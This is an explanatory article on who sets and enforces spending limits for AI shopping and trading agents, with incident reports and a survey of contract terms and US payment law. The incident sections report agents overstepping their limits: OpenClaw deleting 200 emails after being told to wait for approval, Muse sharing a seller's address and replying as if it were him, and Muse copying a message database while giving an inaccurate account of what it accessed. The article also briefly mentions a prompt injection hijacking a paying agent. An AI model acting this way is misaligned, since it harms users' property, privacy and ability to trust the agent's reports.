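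But the agent drafts the mandate. If it took "up to $800" to mean the price before delivery and tax, it might set the ceiling at $900. The buyer might approve this without noticing, and the $825 order would then pass every check. Her signature would be evidence that she approved $900, even though she meant $800. To catch such errors, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy before she approves. A merchant that is unsure what she wants can also ask her to return and confirm, but both steps help only if she reads what she approves.

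The buyer also depends on the screen that shows her the mandate. In AP2, this screen is called the "trusted surface", and a language model may not run it. The agent's provider may also supply the trusted surface, and a single company may fill all five of the protocol's roles. In some cases, the shop and the payment companies accept a signature that wasn't made with the buyer's own credential because they trust the agent's provider. The signature then amounts to the provider's assurance that she approved.

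In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, points out that a signature can't prove the agent understood the family's wishes, acted in their interest or was free of outside incentives.

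Someone can also mislead the agent before the user signs. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), an independent analysis, found that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent when someone has manipulated the information behind it. The analysis used a purpose-built test system because no complete public deployment existed.

### Who decides what a mandate can say

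Wagman wants mandates to include conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 allows new conditions, but someone first has to define each one precisely, including how to test it, and the shop's software then has to support it. A user can therefore sign only the limits that the standard's developers and the software companies have made available.

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Two FIDO working groups are developing standards for agents. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group on authentication, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group on payments. These companies know how payments work and can put a standard into wide use. But all the named chairs come from businesses that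 build agents, sell goods or process payments, and none from a consumer organisation.

A bank may still be unable to check a charge against the user's instructions. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework to give them access to that information.

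### Approval for every purchase

OpenAI took a simpler approach with ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and is initially available only to some ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. The user approves every purchase: she sees the merchant, items, total and card, then confirms with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.

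The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent and the shop never see the real number. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy.

OpenAI wrote this rule, and users can't yet replace it with their own. Other companies can still stop a purchase after the user approves it. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports that some websites may block agents by accident and that fraud systems may reject legitimate orders. OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention companies to reduce these errors. Most users will never have heard of these companies, but their risk scores help determine what an agent can buy.

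Wagman thinks requiring approval for every purchase won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that always needs approval is just a faster checkout button. That is true of routine purchases such as printer ink. But in Yan's experiment, approving every action gave better, though imperfect, protection than standing rules, so the limits that replace approval would have to provide more of the protection.

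Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* lists spending limits, product categories and time periods among the controls OpenAI plans to give users. OpenAI will then have to decide what applies to a user who turns on delegation but leaves the limits blank. Coinbase and Circle have chosen opposite defaults for that case. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases at launch, so for now it has less reason to favour a high cap than a company that earns a fee on each sale has. That could change if it starts charging merchants.

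### Written policies on a blockchain

Limits matter even more on a blockchain, where a user usually has no bank to reverse a bad payment. Newton Protocol, a system for checking blockchain transactions, provides policy templates that developers can adapt. Its *AI Agent Security* presents them as short programs in Rego, a language for writing rules. Each begins with "default allow = false", so the policy denies any transaction that its rules don't explicitly allow.

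The spending template allows a transaction if its value is no higher than the "max_agent_spend" figure. Newton wrote this rule, and the developer who sets up the wallet supplies the figure. Other templates restrict the agent to approved contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) or limit how much it can do in an hour. The wallet sends each proposed transaction to Newton's network, which checks it against the policy and returns a signed result. The wallet goes ahead only if the policy allows the transaction.

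Templates that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. In Rego, separate "allow" rules in one policy are normally alternatives, so a transaction passes if it satisfies any of them. If a developer included the spending rule and the approved-contract rule separately, a small payment to an unknown contract would pass, and so would a huge payment to an approved one, though the developer might think that both limits applied. To apply both, the developer has to put both conditions in a single rule. A user who reads that her wallet has "a spending cap and a list of approved contracts" couldn't tell whether each payment has to meet both limits or just one.

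Magic Labs, Newton's main developer, announced VaultKit in *Newton Mainnet Beta* (2026). VaultKit is a set of Newton policies for vaults, which are pooled funds on a blockchain. A vault's manager, called a curator, chooses and combines the policies, so the vault's investors rely on limits that the curator selected from the company's options.

Vincent, an agent system from the blockchain company Lit Protocol, gives more of this work to app developers. Blockworks' *Onchain AI agents move from demo to deployment* reports that developers write the policies and users adjust the ones they are shown. Secure hardware holds the wallet's signing key in separate parts and signs only transactions that pass the policy check. Developers also choose the data sources and any protection against outdated prices. Two Vincent apps could therefore offer the same "spend policy" even if only one of them rejects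 hour-old prices.

| Design | Who writes the rule | What applies if the user sets nothing | Who can change it | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Agent Controls | Coinbase writes the types of limit, the user sets amounts | No cap on orders | The logged-in user | Coinbase's servers |
| AP2 mandate | The agent drafts it, the user approves it | No mandate, so no purchase | The user, by approving a new mandate | The merchant and payment companies |
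| ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI | Approval for every purchase | OpenAI | The wallet, before the card network issues a token |
| Newton and VaultKit | A template author, then a developer or curator | The developer's or curator's policy | Whoever has the right to update the policy | The wallet or vault, using a signed result |
| Vincent | The app developer | The app developer's settings | The developer, and the user within the options offered | The hardware that holds the signing key |

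### One check, from rule to signature

An invented case shows how such a policy uses outside data. A saver puts $10,000 into a blockchain wallet that an agent manages, and she accepts the policy template that comes with it. The agent proposes to buy 2,000 units of a token that is meant to stay close to one dollar. The seller wants $0.98 for each, or $1,960 in total. The template allows the purchase only if it satisfies all four of these rules:

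| Rule | Information used | Who supplies it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $2,000 on a trade | Total of $1,960 | The proposed transaction | Pass |
| Pay at most 1% above the market price | Market price of $0.99 | A price company | Pass |
| Buy only tokens rated B or better | Rating of A | A ratings company | Pass |
| Don't pay anyone on the sanctions list | No match for the seller's address | A compliance company | Pass |

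The wallet sends the proposed purchase to the network that evaluates the policy. The network fetches the price, the rating and the sanctions data, then applies the four rules. For the price rule, it adds 1% to $0.99 and gets a maximum of just under $1.00, which is above the seller's price of $0.98. Since the purchase passes every rule, the network signs a result for this transaction. The wallet verifies the signature and pays the seller $1,960. If the purchase had failed any rule, the wallet would not have paid.

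VaultKit gets this kind of information from several companies. RedStone supplies prices, Credora supplies risk ratings, and Chainalysis supplies risk monitoring and guidelines for complying with US sanctions. Vaults.fyi and Webacy assess the condition of vaults and the reputation of wallets.

The signed pass shows that the network applied this policy to this transaction and that the transaction passed, but not that the token was worth $0.99. Newton describes its evaluation as decentralised, which should make it harder for one dishonest participant to fake a result. But if every participant reads the same faulty price, they will all sign a result based on that error.

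### How a stale price lets a bad trade through

Now suppose the token lost much of its financial backing half an hour ago and trades at $0.60. The price feed stopped updating just before the fall and still shows $0.99. A seller who knows the feed is out of date offers 2,000 units at $0.98. The agent reads the same feed and sees a small discount, so it proposes the purchase. The purchase passes all four rules, as before.

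The saver pays $1,960 for tokens worth $1,200 and loses $760. The software enforces her policy correctly, and the agent stays within every limit. If the policy caps each trade but not the daily total, the agent could make the same purchase five times, spending $9,800 and losing $3,800.

RedStone's head of partnerships says in the VaultKit announcement that "a policy is only as strong as the data behind it." Sean Li, a co-founder of Magic Labs, argues for enforced policies by recalling trading bots that kept putting money into a collapsing market in March because they "did exactly what they were told". Software that enforces a policy also follows its instructions exactly, so it would have stopped those bots only if its rules covered the danger and its data showed it in time.

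Halborn, a blockchain security company, recommends that agents reject data older than a set age. A five-minute limit would have blocked the saver's purchase, but if a feed updates once an hour, the same limit would block trades for 55 minutes of every hour. A rating that changes monthly needs a different limit, so the template's author has to choose one for each feed.

Halborn also recommends consulting several sources. A second price feed might have exposed the error, unless both feeds took their prices from the same exchange. Halborn sells security advice and offers no data on how well these precautions work, but the reasoning holds in the saver's case.

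### Who can change the rule or the data

The wallet enforces the $2,000 limit on each trade, so the saver no longer has to trust the agent to stay under it. She now relies on the template's author, who allowed a 1% margin on the price and set no limit on how old that price could be. She also relies on three data companies and on everyone who can change the data or the template after she has accepted it.

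Newton advertises that developers can update a policy without replacing the wallet's contract. The template's author could therefore add the missing age limit soon after the first bad trade. But anyone who holds or steals the right to update the policy could also raise the $2,000 cap without the saver doing anything. A waiting period before changes take effect would give her time to object or withdraw her money, but it would also delay urgent repairs.

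A data supplier can loosen a policy without changing its text. If the ratings company relaxes its standards and gives a B to tokens that used to get a C, the rule will still read "B or better" but will allow riskier purchases. Sanctions lists have a similar weakness. Halborn warns that newly sanctioned addresses take time to reach a feed, and that an attacker with access to the feed could remove addresses. An agent tends to accept the feed's data without checking it elsewhere.

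Records could help a user find out what went wrong. Magic Labs promises signed and timestamped results that investors and regulators can read. It also says Newton can enforce a rule without revealing the underlying data. That protects confidential information, but a saver who sees only "pass" can't tell that the price was half an hour old. The record would need to include the price, its source and its age, or at least let an independent auditor inspect them. Even a complete record wouldn't establish who has to pay, especially since companies at each stage often disclaim responsibility in their terms.

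### When a feed goes silent

If a data feed returns nothing, rather than stale data, the policy must either block the transaction or let it through. Halborn recommends blocking it and referring it to a person if necessary. If the policy let it through, an attacker could disable a rule by knocking its feed offline. Blocking prevents this, although the attacker could still do the same to stop the agent from trading.

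Coinbase refuses an order that it can't value, but only if the user has set a limit that applies. A user who kept the preset doesn't get this protection. MetaMask can't always estimate how much a transaction will take out of the wallet, and it tells users to rely on their lists of approved destinations when it can't. The agent could then still send too much money to an approved address.

Newton's templates appear to block transactions when information is missing, because they start from "default allow = false". For example, one template compares the agent's spending in the last hour with a maximum. If the spending figure is missing, the comparison fails and the transaction stays blocked. But a rule that allows payments to anyone *not* on a sanctions list could let every payment through if the list is missing, because Rego would treat "not on the list" as true. The payments would then go through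 unless other software detected the problem. Both kinds of rule work while the data is available, so ordinary testing might not reveal the difference.

Blocking every trade when price feeds fail can also lose the saver money, because feeds may fail during a market crash, when she most needs her agent to sell. A policy could block purchases and still allow sales, much as Coinbase exempts orders that close a position from its caps. But with no price to check against, the agent might sell a token worth $0.60 for $0.30. If the saver accepts the template, its author decides whether she risks being unable to sell or selling for far too little.

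## Incident reports and what they show about the limits

In March 2026, automated software handling real deposits made a mistake similar to the stale-price error that lost the fictional saver $760. The reports on that case and three others from the same year are detailed enough to show roughly what limit applied, who wrote it and whether software enforced it. In some cases, nobody had set a usable limit, or the limit existed only as an instruction. In others, software enforced a limit that was itself wrong or relied on wrong data.

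### A wallet with no cap

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 of the cryptocurrency SOL and the goal of turning it into $1 million. Pash said he had told the bot to "make no mistakes" in a post quoted by HODLFM, a cryptocurrency news site.

Strangers then created a token with the bot's name and, according to ForkLog, gave the bot about 5% of the supply. On 22 February a user of the social network X asked it for 4 SOL, worth about $310, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot sent him all its Lobstar tokens. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* quotes a later post in which the bot's account gave the intended amount as "four dollars".

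Accounts of the loss differ. Finder, a personal finance site, reports the bot's own figure of about $250,000. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publicly logs AI incidents, gives $441,000 in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth because the token had few buyers.

The intended amount is also unclear. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the bot sent about 52,439,000 tokens instead of 52,439. If the larger number of tokens was worth $250,000, the smaller number was worth $250, which is close to the value of the 4 SOL requested but much more than four dollars.

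Software can't enforce "Make no mistakes" because the instruction doesn't specify a sum, recipient or action. A cap on each transfer would probably have blocked this one if it had covered every token. A cap on SOL alone would have missed the Lobstar tokens, which Pash never put in the wallet. Coinbase's advice to fund an agent only with what the user can afford to lose has the same weakness, because the balance limits losses only while nobody else adds to it.

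Pash published a retrospective the next day. Finance Magnates found no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer and no further details about safeguards.

### An address the agent could share

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of a Guardian investigation, a buyer named Usman asked about a keyboard. Muse agreed a price and sent him Robb's address. When Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was outside, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Usman left after 20 minutes, and an hour later he received an apology, written as if from Robb, for getting "tied up".

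This is the best supported of the personal cases, because the buyer and the seller both spoke to the Guardian. It is less certain what Robb had authorised. He says he entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to share it with buyers or accept offers without asking him. The buyer would eventually need the address, so Muse needed a rule about when to send it and whether to ask first. Robb doesn't seem to have written one, which left the decision to Meta's defaults and the model's judgement.

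Muse also told Usman that Robb was at home, though it had no way to know whether he was. Asking Robb to approve the pickup would have solved both problems, since he could have refused the sale or suggested another time.

David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, replied publicly on 28 September and offered to investigate Robb's case. Celebitchy's *Facebook's AI agent sent a marketplace buyer to someone's house without permission* reproduces his post, in which he added that when Meta had looked into similar earlier reports, Muse had consistently been following users' directions. Meta later talked through the failure with Robb, who also made amends with the buyer, according to Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

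Robb's own change was to give Muse a new instruction. TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'* quotes him telling it, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me." The rule has the right content, but he gave it in a chat message, and a safety researcher had already learned in February how such an instruction can fail.

### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete but added, "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

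Yue wrote the limit herself and stated it clearly. According to Dataconomy, her real inbox was large enough to trigger a process that removed the instruction. Language models can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software often condenses the earlier part of a long session, and an instruction such as "wait for my approval" can get lost. The weeks of success on the test inbox were weak evidence that the agent would obey the limit in her real one, because a small inbox may never have triggered the process.

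The OECD's log entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), describes the cause differently. Its AI-generated summary attributes the deletions to an agent that "ignored her commands". Better training might help if the agent had the instruction and broke it. But if the instruction was no longer in the text the model received, even a perfectly obedient model could have deleted the emails.

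An enforced limit would work in either case. With read-only access to her mail, OpenClaw could still have suggested deletions, but the mail service would have refused to carry them out. Yan discusses the incident in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* and adds that a person who tries to step in once an agent is running may be too late.

Yue described the incident herself in a post that, according to Fortune (2026), made her the most talked about person at Meta for a day. The agent apologised, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes it as saying "It won't happen again." The agent's software had already dropped her instruction, and it could drop this assurance just as easily, because both are just text in a session.

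### A fixed price in a collapsing market

Magic Labs says bots kept funding a market as it collapsed in March 2026. It didn't name the market, but the collapse of a token called USR on 22 March fits the description. The bots appear to have been ordinary programs rather than AI agents, though an AI agent that proposed the same transactions under the same rules would have passed the same checks.

The Resolv system issues USR, a token designed to stay at one dollar. The Block reported in *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026) that an attacker created about 80 million USR with almost no money behind them, and that the price on one exchange fell to $0.025 within 17 minutes. Resolv had set no limit on how many tokens could be created, and one key was enough to create them. An emergency stop needed four signatures and took about three hours.

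The damage spread to Morpho, a system where people borrow the digital dollar USDC against other tokens. Vaults fund these loans, and each vault's curator decides which lending markets the vault may fund. A program called the Public Allocator moves money to markets where borrowers want more. The pseudonymous analyst c4lvin (2026), in *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit*, explains that the program stays within caps the curators set in advance.

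Some of these markets valued USR at a fixed $1. According to Exponential's *The Key That Printed $25 Million*, the fixed price was meant to keep short price swings from forcing the sale of borrowers' collateral, and Morpho lets curators choose the price source. A fixed price does little harm while a token trades near a dollar, but after the crash, USR that cost a fraction of a dollar still counted as a full dollar of collateral. Traders could therefore borrow more than their collateral was worth and had no reason to repay.

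The rush to borrow then attracted more money. According to Chaos Labs' *DeFi's Contagion Loop*, the allocation software checked how much of a market's money borrowers were using, how much interest the market paid and whether the curator's limits allowed more. A market full of bad loans scored well on the first two, and the software did not check whether the curator's approval still made sense.

c4lvin, using figures from Chaos Labs' founder, reports that outstanding loans against USR in the main market totaled only about $4,900 before the attack. About $6.2 million from curators' vaults then went into the affected market, 96% of it from vaults run by the curator Gauntlet. For roughly 90 minutes, borrowers took money out immediately after each automatic allocation.

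Other analysts dispute how much of this the bots caused. OAK Research, a cryptocurrency research firm, first blamed the Public Allocator too, but corrected its account a day later in *The Resolv (USR) Hack* (2026). According to the corrected version, most curators quickly set their caps to zero, and an outsider then pushed vault money into the market by a route the caps didn't cover. Morpho's documentation had warned that zero caps would not prevent losses, but the curators apparently never saw the warning.

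The correction explains the losses of 9summits, a curator, better than it explains Gauntlet's. According to c4lvin, 9summits kept supplying money for about ten hours. OAK Research says 9summits stepped in within an hour and lost $41,000 through the other route shortly after noon, which would account for the ten hours. It is less clear that this route explains Gauntlet's losses early that day, and OAK Research still attributes the $6.2 million to the Public Allocator in its own list of losses. Both accounts also have sources with a stake in the matter, since 9summits helped OAK Research and Chaos Labs sells risk tools. Magic Labs' claim that the bots "did exactly what they were told" is therefore plausible for the first few hours, but perhaps not for the whole loss.

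Chaos Labs' larger total for the incident, about $54.8 million, covers several lending systems and counts money exposed to the collapse, much of which its owners could still recover.

### What the curators chose

Coinlive reports that Morpho's co-founder, Paul Frambot, said in a post that only about 15 of roughly 500 Morpho vaults with more than $10,000 in deposits had significant exposure. Depositors using the same lending system therefore had very different results, depending on what their curators had approved.

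The curators also differed in how they had set up their safeguards. According to Chaos Labs, Morpho's tools let a curator cut off new money automatically when a market's set price moves too far from the real one, but each curator had to arrange this. In DL News' *Onchain asset manager kpk declares 'zero loss to depositors'*, the curator kpk said its own automatic controls blocked new allocations at once, without anyone stepping in, and that its depositors lost nothing. This is the company's own account, and its exposure was small to begin with.

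Many curators may also have relied on someone else's judgement. Five days before the attack, Steakhouse Financial, which Resolv had recently appointed as its risk manager, published a favourable assessment of the system. Steakhouse had no money of its own in USR. c4lvin thinks the report may have encouraged other curators to approve USR markets, although nobody has shown how much weight they gave it. If they did rely on it, depositors' money depended partly on the opinion of a firm they had never chosen.

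Gauntlet announced a compensation plan, according to OAK Research. EtherWorld's *Resolv Moves to Recovery Mode After Exploit Fallout* reports that by the end of March Gauntlet had also removed the affected markets from some of its vaults, and that it said Resolv had not yet produced a plan to cover the losses. Cami, founder of the news site The Defiant, argues more generally that depositors bear the losses when a token like Resolv's fails, because curators rarely have their own capital at risk. *DeFi's Curator Model Faces Scrutiny*, from her newsletter, suggests changing curators' incentives as one remedy.

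After the collapse, kpk said it was making its automatic controls faster. But BingX's *DeFi's hardcoded-oracle failure strikes again* describes an earlier warning to curators, a Morpho vault that fixed another token's price at $1 in January 2025 and trapped lenders when the token's guaranteed value fell to $0.87.

### Sorting the failures by cause

| Case | Limit | Who chose it | Enforced or stated | Main cause |
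|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | "Make no mistakes" | Pash | Stated | No usable limit |
| Muse and the keyboard | No known rule on pickups | Meta's defaults, unless Robb's directions covered it | – | No limit, on Robb's account |
| OpenClaw | Wait for approval | Yue | Stated | Limit not enforced |
| Lending against USR | Collateral worth a fixed $1, caps on new money | Curators | Enforced | Wrong content |
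| Lending against RLP | Collateral valued once a day | Curators chose the source, Resolv's reserves supplied the value | Enforced | Wrong data |

RLP is a second Resolv token whose holders take losses first in return for higher earnings. Robdog, whose company sells protection against such failures, reports that a price feed still valued RLP at $1.29 when it traded at about $0.52. The feed updated once every 24 hours and didn't yet reflect the 80 million new USR.

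The two tokens failed together but need different fixes. The $1 price for USR would have stayed wrong until somebody replaced it, so the mistake was in the rule. RLP's price came from a real calculation that was out of date, so more frequent updates would have helped, provided the calculation included the new tokens.

An enforced limit protects users only if it covers every route to the action. The zero caps were sensible and software enforced them, but money could still reach the market by another route, so they don't fit neatly under any of the four causes. ChatGPT's remote browser, which could open Gmail without asking, had a similar gap.

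Another report about Muse can't be classified. Jason Aten, a journalist at Inc., noticed that the agent knew about a private text conversation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Muse told him that it read only incoming notifications, but he then found it copying his message database. Aten says he never gave it the disk access this should require, while Singleton appeared to blame him. If Aten is right, an enforced limit failed, but if he granted access by accident, the limit worked and the permission was too broad. Muse's explanation doesn't settle which happened, because it didn't match what Aten found on his computer.

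### What case reports cannot show

The people in these stories are unusual users. Yue works on AI safety, Robb and Aten write about technology for a living, and Pash was running a public experiment. They noticed the failures, could describe them and had an audience. Someone without an audience who loses 200 emails may tell only her family, or may never find out why the emails vanished.

Publicity can also reward exaggerating or staging an incident. MEXC's *5 Things We Know About the AI Bot* (2026) reports that Lobstar's token rose by nearly 190% after the transfer and that some users suspected a stunt. They offered no proof, but the bot's account remains the main source for what it had meant to send.

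Incident databases whose entries start from news coverage have this bias too, so counting their entries mostly measures what journalists chose to cover. The OECD's entries on Lobstar Wilde and OpenClaw have AI-generated summaries, and they repeat one of several loss figures and a doubtful explanation of the deleted emails.

News reports rarely cover limits that work. If a wallet had refused to send Lobstar's tokens, its owner would have seen an error message and nobody would have written about it. kpk did publicise its success, but it manages other people's money, so it had a commercial reason to. Collections of cases therefore include many limits that failed and very few that held, and they can't show which kind of limit fails least often.

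The March collapse is a partial exception, because blockchain transactions are public and outsiders can trace losses that nobody reports. Frambot's figure of 15 vaults out of 500 even includes a denominator, but it covers one event on one lending system and doesn't show how often such events happen.

Calculating how often consumer agents fail requires a count of the tasks they handle, and that count is missing. The Guardian's figure of 3 million downloads for Muse doesn't show how many people let it sell anything. If each download led to one sale, mishandling one pickup in a hundred would produce 30,000 cases like Robb's, and mishandling one in a million would produce three. A newspaper could have found his story at either rate. Meta could narrow the range by publishing how many sales Muse has arranged, how often it shared an address without asking, and how many sellers complained.

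## Who bears the loss under contracts and current law

After the USR collapse, Gauntlet announced a plan to compensate its depositors, but few users of AI agents can expect a similar offer. When an agent makes a bad trade or books the wrong hotel, who bears the loss depends first on the terms the user accepted along with the defaults, and then on payment law, most of which long predates software that can make purchases.

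### The terms that come with a trading agent

In August 2026, Finder compared the public disclosures of five American platforms that offer trading agents: Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. All five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Finder earns money from featured partners, which could make it lenient, but the firms' own available documents mostly support its reading, and some are harsher than its summary.

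Robinhood lets customers connect an outside agent to a separate trading account. Its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, states that customers assume all risk for the orders their agent places and that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* adds that "all investment decisions are yours", although customers can tell an agent to trade without asking them first. Robinhood's position is fair for outside agents, which the customer picks and the company can't inspect, but weaker for the agents it now offers inside its own app.

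Public, another investing app, built its agent tool itself. The tool turns a customer's typed instructions into confirmation screens, and once she confirms them, it keeps trading without further notice. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, she is solely responsible for checking those screens, monitoring the agent and acting immediately to limit losses. Public also accepts no responsibility for the result if outside data is late or wrong, such as a price feed she uses to trigger a sale.

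Public also excludes liability for any damage related to "Content", a term that includes the tool's interpretations of her instructions, so damage from a mistranslated instruction seems to be excluded. For other damage, she can recover at most what she paid for the service in the previous 12 months, which would be $120 at an imagined price of $10 a month and nothing for a free service. She also promises to cover Public's losses and legal costs from claims related to her use of the tool. These clauses apply only as far as the law allows, and a court might refuse to enforce some of them.

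SoFi's Composer leaves less to the AI. According to SoFi (2026), the AI helps an investor write a strategy as fixed rules, which the platform then carries out automatically. The investor can trace a loss more easily because she can compare each trade with a rule she approved. Under Finder's reading of the terms, she still bears the loss.

Users of Coinbase's agent service also assume the risk for its transactions, and The Paypers notes that the new controls don't change this. A cap limits the loss, but the user still bears it. Coinbase Advisor, a separate product, is a registered adviser and a fiduciary, so it has a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. Even so, Finder found that its terms make customers fully responsible for their own trading.

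Switching firms would not help customers much. Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions, and tastytrade, a broker not included in Finder's comparison, makes customers "solely responsible" for reviewing orders.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) replaces assets that go missing from American brokerage accounts when a broker fails, up to $500,000, including up to $250,000 in cash. According to Finder, it does not cover falls in value or claims about bad investment advice. If an agent spends $10,000 on shares that fall to $4,000, SIPC does not cover the $6,000 loss, because the shares are still in the account. Cryptocurrency held through Robinhood has no SIPC protection.

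### One holiday and three kinds of payment

Wagman's example of the family holiday, booked within its $5,000 budget but for the wrong weekend and too far from the beach, is a useful test of payment law because nobody stole anything. In the full example, the agent also accepted a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that removed the checked bags. To see how the law treats different payments, suppose that the agent spent $4,800 in three ways:

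| Payment | Main rule | Likely result against the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel, $1,500 by debit card | Regulation E | No refund |
| Flights, $2,600 by credit card | Regulation Z | Authorised, but the family can try to dispute the purchase |
| Boat trip, $700 by wire | Article 4A | No refund if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what a consumer can lose through an "unauthorized" transfer, often to $50 or less if she reports it quickly. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone else starts it without actual authority and she receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave the means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. The Consumer Financial Protection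 Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* counts debit cards, PINs, and anything else a consumer may use to start a transfer as means of access. That probably includes a stored card number or a bank login.

The exclusion applies even if the other person does more than the cardholder allowed. A mother who lends her son a debit card for groceries is liable if he buys a games console with it, unless she had already notified the bank. Similarly, the family's bank doesn't have to refund the cost of the hotel just because the agent chose badly.

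The hotel payment counts as authorised even though software is not a "person". If the agent is only a tool, the mother made the payment herself, and the rule protects her only from payments by others. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, the payment is still authorised because she gave that company her card.

A hijacked agent is a harder case. Suppose a criminal hides a command on a web page that makes the agent send him money. The user gave her card only to the agent, and she gets nothing in return for the payment. She could reasonably argue that the transfer was unauthorised, though the bank could answer that she had authorised the agent that made it.

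Regulation Z, the rule for credit cards, recognises more kinds of authority. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), a charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers what naturally goes with that permission, such as paying a booking fee. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for her.

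Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a cardholder can be liable for charges that exceed a limit they set privately. In *Towers World Airways* (1991), a company let a pilot buy fuel with its card for some flights, and he used it for others. A federal appeals court held the company liable for the charges. The airline in the holiday example is in much the same position as the fuel sellers, because it saw a valid card and knew nothing about the family's dates.

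A cardholder can also create this appearance of authority after a purchase. Rogers (2004), writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered a case in which an employee had used her employer's American Express card. Both sides agreed that she had neither actual nor implied authority, but the court found apparent authority because the employer had kept paying statements that listed her charges. Someone who pays her card bill for months without checking what her AI agent bought could weaken her case in the same way. State law decides whether apparent authority exists, so results may differ between states.

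Robinhood offers a virtual credit card for AI agents, and the terms in its *Agentic Credit Card* make the customer "solely responsible" for what the agent buys. A card issuer can't use its terms to remove the federal protection against unauthorised charges. But Robinhood's customers agree that they are "authorizing the AI Agent to conduct transactions", which suggests that the agent's purchases never qualify for that protection. Customers can either approve each purchase or set a monthly limit, and Robinhood describes turning approval off as the customer's decision.

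The family could also dispute the charge for the flights under Regulation Z, which lets a cardholder contest a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed. According to an undated legal briefing on Mondaq, this gives her more room to dispute charges than debit card users have. The briefing predicts that the merchant will in practice bear the loss when a dispute succeeds, and that some customers will claim a delivery failure when they merely regret the purchase.

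On these facts the dispute would be weak. The airline agreed to fly the family on a particular date without checked bags, and it is ready to do so. The family objects that their agent should never have agreed to this. Their case would be stronger if the airline had changed the flight after booking or if its own agent had misdescribed the fare.

Wire transfers offer customers the least protection. State law governs them through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state has adopted in nearly identical form. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to her phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if she did not authorise it. If an agent logs in with her credentials, passes the check and sends $700 to a boat owner,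 the bank doesn't have to ask whether her family wanted the payment.

### What the card networks add

Card networks can impose duties on agent providers by contract, without new legislation. According to the Mondaq briefing, a company that provides agent payments on Visa's network must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance on agent payments, and its Agent Pay programme registers and verifies agents before they can buy.

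These duties fit the holiday example fairly well. A provider that had recorded the family's dates and checked the booking against them would have caught the wrong weekend. They help less with the hotel, because software can enforce a maximum distance from the beach only if someone states one.

A network can fine a provider that breaks its rules, but the family doesn't automatically receive any of that money. According to the briefing, customers can still sue a provider that follows the rules, either for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave it. The rules might help the family indirectly by ensuring that there is a record of their request.

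### The dispute that payment law leaves open

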